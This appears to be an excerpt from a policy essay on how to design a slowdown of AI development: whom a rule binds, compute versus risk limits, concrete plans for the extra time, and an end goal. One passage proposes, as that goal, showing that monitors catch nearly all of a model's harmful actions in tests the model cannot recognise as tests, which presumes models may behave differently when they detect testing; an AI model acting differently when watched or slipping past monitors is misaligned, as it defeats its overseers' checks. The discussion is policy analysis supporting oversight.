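| OpenAI's limits | Companies that agree | Perplexity and other measures | Learning to understand and monitor AI | A safety milestone that nobody has set |

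The delay from a proposal depends on which developers it binds and how far behind the others are. A rule that covers only one company probably gains weeks. A rule that covers all American companies might gain months, or longer if foreign developers depend heavily on those companies. A delay of several years needs an agreement that includes China.

The rule should measure something that is hard to fake and closely tied to the actual danger. It should also cover models that companies use internally. A limit on computing power is easy to check, but developers can use better methods to build more capable models without exceeding it. A limit on risk addresses the danger more directly but depends on opinions about how large the risk is. Using both limits is safer than relying on only one.

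A proposal to slow AI development should include a plan for the extra time that names the work, the people who will do it and the result they expect. For example, the plan might move 100 engineers to security. "Giving society time to prepare" is too vague to count. A delay causes deaths, and it may achieve nothing if nobody can say what it will make safer.

The slowdown should end when developers reach a stated goal, such as showing that monitors catch nearly all of a model's harmful actions in tests that the model can't recognise as tests. Without a goal, the slowdown can run out before it achieves anything, or continue indefinitely because no official wants to take responsibility for ending it. A law can guard against an indefinite slowdown by expiring on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it.
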